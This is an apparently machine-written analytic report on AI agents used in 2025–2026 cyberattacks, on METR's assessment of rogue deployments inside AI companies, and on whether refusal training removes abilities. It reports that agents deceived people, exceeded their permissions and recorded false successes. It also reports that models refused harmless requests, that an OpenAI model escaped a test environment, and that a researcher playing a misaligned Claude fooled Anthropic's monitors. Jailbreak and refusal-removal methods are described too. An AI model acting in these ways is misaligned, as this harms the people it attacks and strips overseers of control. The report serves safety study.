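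Reuters identified some of the victims from the Cairn records, including the tractor maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. In one attack on a large company, the agents found no flaw in its main public application. They searched for other systems connected with the company, found a control panel and identified a subtle weakness in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said he had expected agents to need some supervision and no longer thought so.

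Most attempts failed. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that NorForge had an average success rate of about 10 per cent across three groups of attackers. The largest group ran 1,139 of the 1,269 attack projects, and its longest project lasted over five days. A criminal can profit from a 10 per cent success rate at this price, but those would be poor odds for an AI system with only one attempt.

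The cost is the least certain of the campaign's figures. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, adds that NorForge had no usage data to calculate from and that the estimate leaves out the campaign's other costs. The figures are consistent with each other, since NorForge estimated an average of about $5 per job, including failures, and ten jobs for each success would cost $50.

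It is also uncertain which model did the hacking. Reuters describes a mixture of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI and Anthropic's Claude Code. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, cites as evidence a component whose name combines Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fagerland supposes that the attacker ran that model inside Anthropic's software. If he is right, Claude Code supplied only the scaffolding, and a cheap DeepSeek model was enough for the hacking.

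No one knows how much data the attacker took, if any. Deere told Reuters it had no indication that sensitive information was accessed. SharkNinja said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information, and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins, and the other victims in the Cairn records did not reply. Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted access to shops and their payment systems for later use. The agents are therefore known to have carried out the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access to a system), but no theft or profit has been proven.

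The evidence for most of the 100 break-ins is the agents' own records, and the Claude agents of 2025 recorded false successes. The Russian site notes that the news outlet The Next Web could not confirm all of the intrusions. However, replies from several victims support the NorForge count, which is more evidence than Anthropic offered for GTG-1002.

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, studied a third set of attacks that used Cairn. Its researchers think that one person or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got in or took data at 10 of them. That success rate is far higher than in the shop campaign, but the operator gave Cairn more than a one-line goal in at least one task. That task included addresses, group names and shared passwords that someone had already gathered for several sites of a company that supplies chip-making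 equipment.

These 10 cases involved old, familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and published flaws that the victims had not fixed. The researchers concluded that AI had raised the number of attacks without making them more sophisticated. In Amazon's university case, however, the agents found a flaw nobody had reported. One exception among so many attacks suggests that agents can find new flaws but do not need them against most targets.

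The Israeli company Gambit Security established that large-scale theft took place in a separate campaign against online retailers. The operator used Cairn and two other agent programs and stole more than 600,000 payment card records. Help Net Security gives the number of companies as at least 27, and Reuters gives it as 25.

### What Google and the FBI reported

Google investigates break-ins through its security company Mandiant and monitors its Gemini models for abuse, so it has evidence from both victims and attackers. Its 2026 reports made gradually stronger claims about AI autonomy.

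In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a widely used administration tool, but only if the attacker already had a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. AI helped find a way in, and humans kept control of the later steps. They had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented this.

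By September, Google had investigated an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched IP addresses to avoid blocks. But Google said in the report describing this attack that it had not yet observed "fully autonomous pipelines" in use against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

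In the same month, Anthropic described operations that ran with minimal human input. The two companies may have been looking at different attackers, but both statements could be true even of the same attackers. People still chose the targets and judged the results in Anthropic's most autonomous cases, and Google's phrase would exclude an attack that needed a person at any point.

According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google reported on 16 November that it had for the first time seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human in the loop. The evidence was an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI models. When a maker of popular web software announced a fix, the system compared the code before and after, located the flaw that the fix removed, and wrote and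 ran a program to exploit it. The attacker could then target sites that had not yet installed the fix.

The claim covers finding a way in and exploitation. It also covers an easier form of finding a way in, where the repair points to the flaw. The agents at the East Asian university had no such hint. Their attack began two months before Google's report, so "first" means the first case Google saw.

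The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and for planting hidden access points on victims' machines. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes the scripts as support for later activity, so they are not evidence that agents ran the later stages. Her headline goes beyond what Google found. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* is more careful and notes that Google distinguished its cases from attacks that are autonomous from start to finish. A note in the server's settings called the system a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also found data stolen from victims on the server.

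Google also saw limits to AI's use in attacks. The freely available attack programs, such as Cairn, are fast but leave traces that make them easier to detect. That is acceptable to criminals who can move on to another target, but it would be a problem for an AI system that had to stay hidden from its developer. AI also still produces many attack programs that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs for them appeared online. None of them worked, and security researchers had to check each one.

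In an alert of 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, another free program that coordinates AI agents through several phases of an intrusion. It said attackers had used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, technology and other sectors. In its public statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau added that the program lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. The statement does not include the number of victims or specify which phases ran without a person. It is good evidence that such tools have spread, but it doesn't show much about how autonomous the attacks were.

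The table shows how humans and AI divided the work in each case. The column for humans lists only the steps investigators documented, so the people involved may have done more.

| Case | Date | AI's part | Humans' part | Outcome | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | September 2025 | Reconnaissance, finding flaws, exploitation, spreading, sorting data | Scaffolding, targets, approvals at each escalation, checking results | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions | Anthropic |
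| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | Rebuilding malicious programs, phishing, renewing tokens and copying files unattended; intrusions under direction | Each targeting decision, direction inside networks | Over 20 targets; more than 300,000 identity records from one victim | Anthropic |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking group | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | Zero-day research and collection of public material unattended; help with intrusions | Setting up the loops, hands-on intrusions in China | About 50 targets; over a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Anthropic |
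| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Disrupted December 2025 to August 2026 | Nearly all of the work in one large break-in; spreading and theft in others | Goals, tricking employees, extortion | Data from hundreds of organisations or more | Anthropic |
| Cairn, universities | From September 2026 | Reconnaissance to exploitation, including a zero-day | Target list, one-line goal, one later session | Full control of a university server | Amazon, via Help Net Security |
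| Cairn, online shops | From 25 September 2026 | Reconnaissance to persistence | Targets, under 100 characters of instructions | Over 1,200 sites tried, over 100 companies breached; theft not established | NorForge, via Reuters |
| Cairn, 19 organisations | August and September 2026 | Reconnaissance to theft | Targets, goals, some intelligence gathered beforehand | Access or data at 10 organisations | Palo Alto Networks, via Help Net Security |
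| Six-hour credential theft | April to June 2026 | Building and running the scanning campaign | Prompt and instructions; AI's role in the first break-in unclear | Thousands of stolen credentials | Google, via Help Net Security |
| exploit_agent | Reported 16 November 2026 | Finding repaired flaws, writing and launching attacks | Setting up the system; later stages unclear | Stolen data on the server; number of victims not given | Google, via Help Net Security |
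| ARTEX | Since at least August 2026 | Several phases, not specified | Not specified | Attacks across many sectors; number not given | FBI, via ETV Bharat |

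## What did the human operators supply?

In each of these cyberattacks, people supplied something that an AI system acting alone would have to replace or do without. The table lists eight recurring contributions and shows, for each, whether a misaligned system would need it and how far agents in 2026 could have managed without a person.

| What people supplied | Would a misaligned system need it? | Could agents do it themselves? |
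|---|---|---|
| The goal | No, it would have its own | Not applicable |
| The targets | Yes, but different ones | Partly: they found targets of a given kind |
| Accounts and servers | Yes | Partly |
| Scaffolding | Yes | Yes, much of it is free to download |
| Approval at key points | No | Not applicable |
| Checking of false results | Yes | Yes, where a quick test exists |
| Turning loot into money | Only in part | Little evidence |
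| Avoiding arrest | Yes, as avoiding detection and shutdown | Poorly |

### Goals, targets and approvals

A misaligned system would have its own goal, and the cyber cases show how little detail an agent needs to pursue one. The operator who attacked online shops gave his agents only very short instructions, and part of that text was advice on methods.

People chose the targets, at least in broad outline, and agents found more within those limits. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 gave its agents types of organisation to look for. According to Anthropic, the agents mapped internet-facing computers, checked them for known flaws, and used the results to expand the target list for the next sweep.

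The human operators kept the decisions that mattered most to them, which reflects what they wanted as much as what the agents could do. Choosing a target for an agent doesn't show that the agent couldn't have chosen one. A misaligned system would also have to choose its own targets, and its goals would differ from a thief's. It would have little use for a shop's payment page, but it might gain a lot from access to its developer's computers.

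GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group of 2025, had its agents stop for human approval at several points. In one database theft that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. A system acting against its developer would have no such reviewer. How much that would hinder it depends on how often the reviewers refused approval, and Anthropic gives no figure. If they approved nearly everything, the reviews kept the group in charge but added little skill. The agents that used the free program Cairn later took over a university server without stopping for approval.

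A misaligned system would face a different kind of approval, meant to keep it out. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to sign off before anyone gets access to a model's weights, the parameters that make up the model, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The report is a video analysis by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk.

### Software, servers and money

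According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, Claude Code could not have run GTG-1002's campaign by itself. The group's scaffolding kept a record of each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. It also connected Claude to a web browser, code analysis tools and machines on which it could run commands. Most of these parts were already on sale or free, and the group's main work was joining them together.

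Within a year, attackers no longer had to build this scaffolding themselves. Anthropic found several groups using PentAGI, a free program that reproduces much of it. A misaligned system could download such a program or write one. The 2025 scaffolding also presented each task so that Claude would not refuse it. A system that wanted to carry out the attack would not need to disguise the tasks from itself, though it might have to deceive any other model whose help it needed.

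Attackers also need accounts and servers. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who went after AI companies, automated some of this work. His bots signed up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and got through the identity checks automatically. He also stole AI keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and his attacks switched to a victim's keys as soon as he had them. The French-speaking activist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

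A stolen API key is less useful to a misaligned system than to a criminal, because it only gives access to a model running on computers the developer controls, and the developer can cancel the key. To escape the developer's control, a system would need a copy of its own weights and hardware to run them on, which the people who used Claude for these crimes did not have to arrange.

Of all the work the human operators did, making money was the most varied. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from a single victim. A suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group ran an online shop for stolen card records. Another operator claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. A misaligned system might skip some of this work, because it could use stolen computing power without selling anything.

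### Checking results and staying hidden

The operators in 2025 had to check Claude's claims themselves because some were false. Later attackers built the checking into their software. GTG-50020's agents retested each reported way into a target and added only the ones that worked to the running report. The French-speaking activist had agents vet the findings of several AI models. This works for claims that can be tested quickly, such as whether a password opens an account, but an agent has no similar test for whether a network's owner has noticed it.

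An AI system would have to hide better than these criminals did, because its developer can switch it off. One ShinyHunters affiliate left the address of his own server exposed, along with several access tokens, and registered a web address that imitated the French national police. He could be careless because an attacker whose account Anthropic bans can open another one or switch to a different model.

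The agents' own methods were conspicuous too. GTG-1002's attack was so long and persistent that it eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Help Net Security reports that Google expects the free attack programs, which are still easy to notice, to become stealthier as their models improve. Until then, the crimes provide very little evidence that an AI system could hide from people looking for it.

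### How much can a few corrections add?

An invented example shows why occasional supervision can matter so much. Suppose that breaking into a hospital takes 20 steps, that an agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and that a single uncorrected failure ends the attack. If the failures are independent, the agent's chance of success is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent.

Now suppose a person watches and puts right 80 per cent of the failures. A step goes wrong only if the agent fails (10 per cent) and the person misses it (20 per cent), which happens 2 per cent of the time. Each step is then 98 per cent reliable, and the chance of success is

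0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, or 67 per cent.

The person makes fewer than two corrections per attack on average. Measured by steps, the agent does over 90 per cent of the work, yet the corrections raise the success rate more than fivefold. So even if Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, as Anthropic estimates, the human contribution could still have decided the outcome.

Better technology could produce the same gain without a person. An agent that failed at only 2 per cent of steps would succeed alone 67 per cent of the time. Automatic tests would also help. If they caught 80 per cent of the failures in 15 of the steps and nothing checked the other five, the agent would succeed about 44 per cent of the time.

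What these percentages are worth depends on the cost of failure. A criminal who tries 1,000 hospitals can expect about 120 break-ins with no supervision at all. He may not bother to supervise, because his own time could be worth more than the extra break-ins. (The 12 per cent resembles the 10 per cent success rate that researchers measured in the largest set of Cairn attacks, but this is a coincidence, since the inputs here are invented.)

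A system that must never be noticed can't accept failures in this way. Suppose every step, successful or not, carries a 1 per cent chance of attracting attention. The system would get through 20 steps unnoticed 82 per cent of the time, but 200 steps only 13 per cent of the time. Each retry after a failure adds more steps at which somebody might notice.

Real attacks differ from the example in two ways. First, failures are not independent, because an agent that lacks a skill will fail whenever the attack requires it, and an agent facing a badly protected network may get everything right. Second, agents can recover from many failures, as they did at the East Asian university, where they got in after many hours of failed attempts. The example therefore underestimates agents when mistakes are harmless and is more accurate when one mistake ends the attack.

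### What METR found inside AI companies

An AI company's staff can investigate the agents working inside the company and shut them down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would survive the company's security and monitoring.

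Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where he played the part of a misaligned Claude and looked for weaknesses in the company's monitoring. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

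METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The motive in this finding is modest. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours suggests that if an agent started a rogue deployment in mid-2026, the most likely reason would be to get extra computing power for its assigned work.

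On means, METR found a sharp contrast. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or the ability to model an adversary, which means predicting what an opponent knows and will do. All three weaknesses correspond to things that people did in the cyberattacks:

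- Strategic judgment is what people used to choose targets and to decide when an attack should go further. Rein wrote a list of 16 good and 16 bad strategies for a misaligned model, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.
- Stealth matches avoiding arrest. The criminals were often poor at it themselves, but they did not depend on it as an AI system would.
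- The ability to model an adversary matches the human part in judging whether a result was real and whether the next step was safe. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had agents that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, but they did not have to predict anything, because they could run the product and see. Investigators at an AI company would not give an agent that kind of feedback.

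METR's findings suggest that AI agents could replace human operators in writing scaffolding and, in part, in supplying servers. Writing scaffolding is ordinary programming, and the results are easy to test. According to 80,000 Hours, an internal agent could also take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, and set up machines to run other agents. Expanding further would require a long series of decisions with no fatal mistake, which is the 20-step problem with many more steps.

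During three weeks inside Anthropic, Rein could disable or fool the company's existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. AI models of that period had to write out their reasoning to do hard work, so METR thought they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude trying to achieve anything significant would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

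METR acknowledges weaknesses in the exercise. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so outsiders can't know whether another company took part and left. The companies could remove confidential details but had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, partly to preserve good relations. These choices probably make the report a little more favorable to the companies than a fully independent audit would have been.

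The age of the findings is a larger problem. They describe agents from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, which is another reason not to take the early findings as reassurance about current models.

### Does a human in the loop make the evidence irrelevant?

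Sceptics can object to every case that a person was involved, so the attack shows nothing about AI acting alone. Whether they are right depends on what the person supplied. One test is to imagine replacing the operator with someone who knows nothing about hacking, types the same opening request and then agrees to everything. The original operator supplied skill if the attack would then have failed, and only a purpose if it would have gone the same way.

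Some operators clearly supplied skill. GTG-20006's operators directed Claude from machine to machine inside their victims' networks. One member of GTG-10007 had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, and the group did much of the work by hand when it broke into networks in China. In these cases the objection holds for the attack as a whole. Someone who saw the supervised agent in the invented example succeed 67 per cent of the time and assumed it would do as well alone would overestimate its ability more than fivefold.

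Even then, the objection does not apply to what the agent did by itself. GTG-10007's agents kept looking for new software flaws while the group's members were away, and the group later confirmed some of the flaws they found. This is evidence about agents finding flaws on their own, whoever led the intrusions. Having an expert involved also doesn't prove that the agent needed one, since a skilled person may step in out of habit or impatience.

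In other cases the operator supplied little except a goal. The shop attacker left his agents to work on their own, the ShinyHunters affiliates often did not understand the networks they were stealing from, and the users of ARTEX, according to the FBI, need almost no expertise. If the operator has almost no skill, the skill must come from the model or its scaffolding. Skilled people wrote the scaffolding, but a misaligned system could use it as easily as a criminal can.

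For attacks like these, the objection is wrong about ability. It still holds for motive and for the accounts and servers that the criminal provided. It also holds for secrecy, because a misaligned system would have to avoid being noticed, which the criminal could tolerate.

Supervision can also change within one campaign. The Cairn operator let his agents find their own way into the first East Asian university but connected them to the second's network himself, so the second attack is weaker evidence of what they could have done alone.

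It is harder to tell what the operators supplied in GTG-1002. In Anthropic's example, an operator spent two to ten minutes on review, which is enough time to approve a plan with little scrutiny, but also enough for an experienced hacker to see that a plan wouldn't work and stop it. A record of the plans the operators rejected, and of what the agents did next, would show which happened.

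## Does safety training remove an ability or only the willingness to use it?

Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but in 2025 the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 got its help anyway. The training had evidently left the skill in place. If safety training usually has this result, a model that refuses every criminal request could still have all the skills a misaligned system would need, and only its tendencies would prevent harm.

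### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a chat model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous collection of writing. Predicting well requires some knowledge of the subject, so the model picks up skills indiscriminately, including some chemistry from textbooks and some hacking from hacking forums.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants, and for a harmful request that answer is a refusal. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the quantity that fine-tuning makes as small as possible. In simplified form it is

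loss = −Σ log p(answer | request)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the wanted answer, and the sum runs over all the examples. If the model assigns a refusal a probability of 1 per cent, that example adds 4.6 to the loss. At 99 per cent it adds 0.01. The loss doesn't measure what the model knows. Erasing the knowledge behind a dangerous answer would lower the loss, but so would making that answer unlikely, which is usually a much smaller change.

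Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Raters also have to mark down needless refusals, because models can easily learn to refuse too much. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned six models on refusals alone, with about 700 examples for each of five kinds of harm. The models then refused 93 to 100 per cent of harmful requests, but also 18.6 to 99.2 per cent of harmless ones. A model that refuses nearly every harmless request has presumably kept at least some of its ability to answer them.

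### How easily the refusals come off

Qi and colleagues tested how much a little more fine-tuning would weaken safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then tried 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories, including malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. The share with the worst possible score rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. For a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, it rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent with ten examples and to about 80 per cent with 50.

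Ten examples can't contain the knowledge needed to answer hundreds of other requests, so the models must have had most of it already. The scoring weakens this inference because GPT-4 judged whether an answer carried out the request, but nobody checked whether the malware would have worked.

Refusals also weakened when nobody was trying to remove them. After one round of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) presents a method for causing this effect deliberately, tested on 16 models, including two Gemini models and one GPT model.

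OpenAI provided better evidence about ability when it removed refusals from its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers.

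In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes small models whose abilities they had chosen themselves. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding the difference. Fine-tuning generally taught the models a small adjustment of this kind, which the researchers call a wrapper, and left the original ability underneath. When they deleted a few of the model's parts, or trained it for a few more steps on the original material, the old ability returned. These were toy systems, but a model the team trained on simple children's stories behaved the same way.

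In larger models, the counterpart of a wrapper may be quite simple. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models. For each model, they subtracted the average point for harmless instructions from the average point for harmful ones, which gave them a direction in that space. Blocking activity along this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding activity along it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

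Blocking the direction barely affected other abilities. The largest Llama 3 model in the study scored 79.8 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9, and 90.8 per cent on school mathematics, down from 91.2. The exception was a test of truthfulness, where scores fell by one to four points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

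Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates it further, reporting that 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. For this question, the number of directions matters less than the fact that someone can switch refusal off and leave the rest of the model nearly intact.

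### Do jailbroken models perform worse?

A jailbreak changes only the input, and there is good evidence that some jailbreaks do harm a model's performance. The effect is hard to measure on truly dangerous requests, because only an expert can tell good bomb instructions from bad ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless subjects. They instructed or fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. Their measure of the damage is

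jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" means the model without any training or instruction to refuse, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

Jailbreaks reduced models' accuracy by as much as 92 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter model normally got 93.9 per cent of school mathematics problems right, but a jailbreak in which another AI model rewrites the request cut that by 91 per cent, to about 8 per cent. The answers could look competent and still be wrong. One jailbroken model explained at length how much more one drug smuggler earned than another and arrived at 7 kilograms, when the answer was 20. It had solved the same problem when the cargo was ordinary.

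Other jailbreaks recovered the ability from the same models, so these losses don't show that refusal training damaged it. Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing largely preserved accuracy, as did a method that fills the input with examples of compliance. A single attack that restores full performance is enough to show that the model kept the ability. The tax therefore measures how much an attack garbles the request or distracts the model.

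Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found the opposite in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran 28 jailbreaks against five Claude models on five tests of biology and other science. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, lost 7.7 per cent when it had the most time to reason.

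The two studies used different attacks, which explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study hide the request in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The strongest attack, an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 per cent. In 92 to 100 per cent of attempts, it also got past the separate program that Anthropic uses to block dangerous exchanges. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

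Agents may be a partial exception. In a preliminary experiment on one agentic task, a selection of jailbreaks cut performance by 40 per cent on average. Zhu and colleagues suspect that small errors in reasoning add up over many steps, but did not test this.

If that figure held for cyberattacks, crimes committed with jailbroken models would understate the danger from a misaligned system. Suppose a jailbreak reduces an agent's success rate by 40 per cent, and the jailbroken agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its attacks. Without that loss it would succeed in 50 per cent, since 30 is 60 per cent of 50. A misaligned system would not need a jailbreak, so it would succeed at the higher rate.

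### Taking the knowledge out

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining, which is called unlearning. Attackers have usually been able to reverse it with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Keeping the model from learning the knowledge during pretraining works better.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training some of these models, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

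The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. If the filtered models had known the material and only been trained to refuse, a few dozen steps might have been enough to bring it back. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a well-equipped attacker could train them further. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time.

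*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations and showed no noticeable loss in biology and other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards.

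A model might need some knowledge of a dangerous subject to recognise what it should refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trained 25 versions of a model on different amounts of correct hazardous information. The better-informed versions tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones on similar subjects, though the correlation was moderate (0.54, where 1 is perfect). By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than the unfiltered one did. This disagreement affects how useful a filtered model would be, but not whether filtering removes knowledge.

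Filtering has two limits that matter more for autonomous AI. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models used it well. An agent that can search the web might therefore find and use at least some of what its developer left out. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than facts about pathogens, because much of it is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

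Filtering training data also seems to work poorly on tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests does not depend on precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would not stop a model from developing unwanted goals.

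### What it means that Claude was deceived

GTG-1002's operators relied on posing as security testers, without retraining Claude or hiding their requests in a cipher. Anthropic likens this cover story to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. The group's software also split up the attack, so Claude, by Anthropic's account, did its part without access to the wider malicious context.

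In the campaign, Claude followed instructions as though the false story it was given were true. The same commands would have been proper work in a real security test, so the case doesn't show that Claude had a harmful aim.

The operators' cover story is slight evidence in Claude's favour, because they probably wouldn't have bothered with one if Claude would have helped people who admitted to spying.

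The security-testing story doesn't excuse everything Claude did, though. In the database theft that Anthropic describes, Claude created a hidden account, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. A security tester might create an account to show it was possible, but has little reason to rank a client's secrets by their usefulness to a spy. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept track of operations over several days, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it lacked the wider context. If the logs showed Claude ignoring clear signs of theft, they would be evidence that it tends to carry on with a task after the reason given for it stops making sense. That would be a failure of judgment rather than a goal of Claude's own, but it would still matter for misalignment, because a misaligned system could tell other models similar lies.

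*Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 research by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions in a model's internal activity for the harmfulness of a request and for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the internal activity still marked the request as harmful. A model in that state has the information that it is being asked to do harm and complies anyway, which is worse evidence about its tendencies than if it had been deceived. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could in principle tell the two cases apart, but Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 includes no such measurement.

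### What refusals show about misalignment

Suppose evaluators ask two models for help with a cyberattack, and only one has the skill to carry it out. If both have had the same refusal training, both might refuse 99 times out of 100. Refusal is then equally likely with or without the skill, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a refusal is not evidence about ability either way. Evaluators who want to know what a misaligned model could do have to test a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A successful jailbreak is much stronger evidence of ability, because a model without the skill could not have done the work.

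Refusal training does at least shape what a model tends to do, and a misaligned system is dangerous because of its tendencies. Jailbreaks can make this protection look weaker than it is, because a criminal can try thousands of inputs until one works, while a model used in an office mostly gets ordinary requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a harmful step in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks. A criminal who finds out what triggers it could get help every time. A company that gives its agents a million tasks a day would see about ten harmful steps a day, which is worrying but far from constant misbehaviour.

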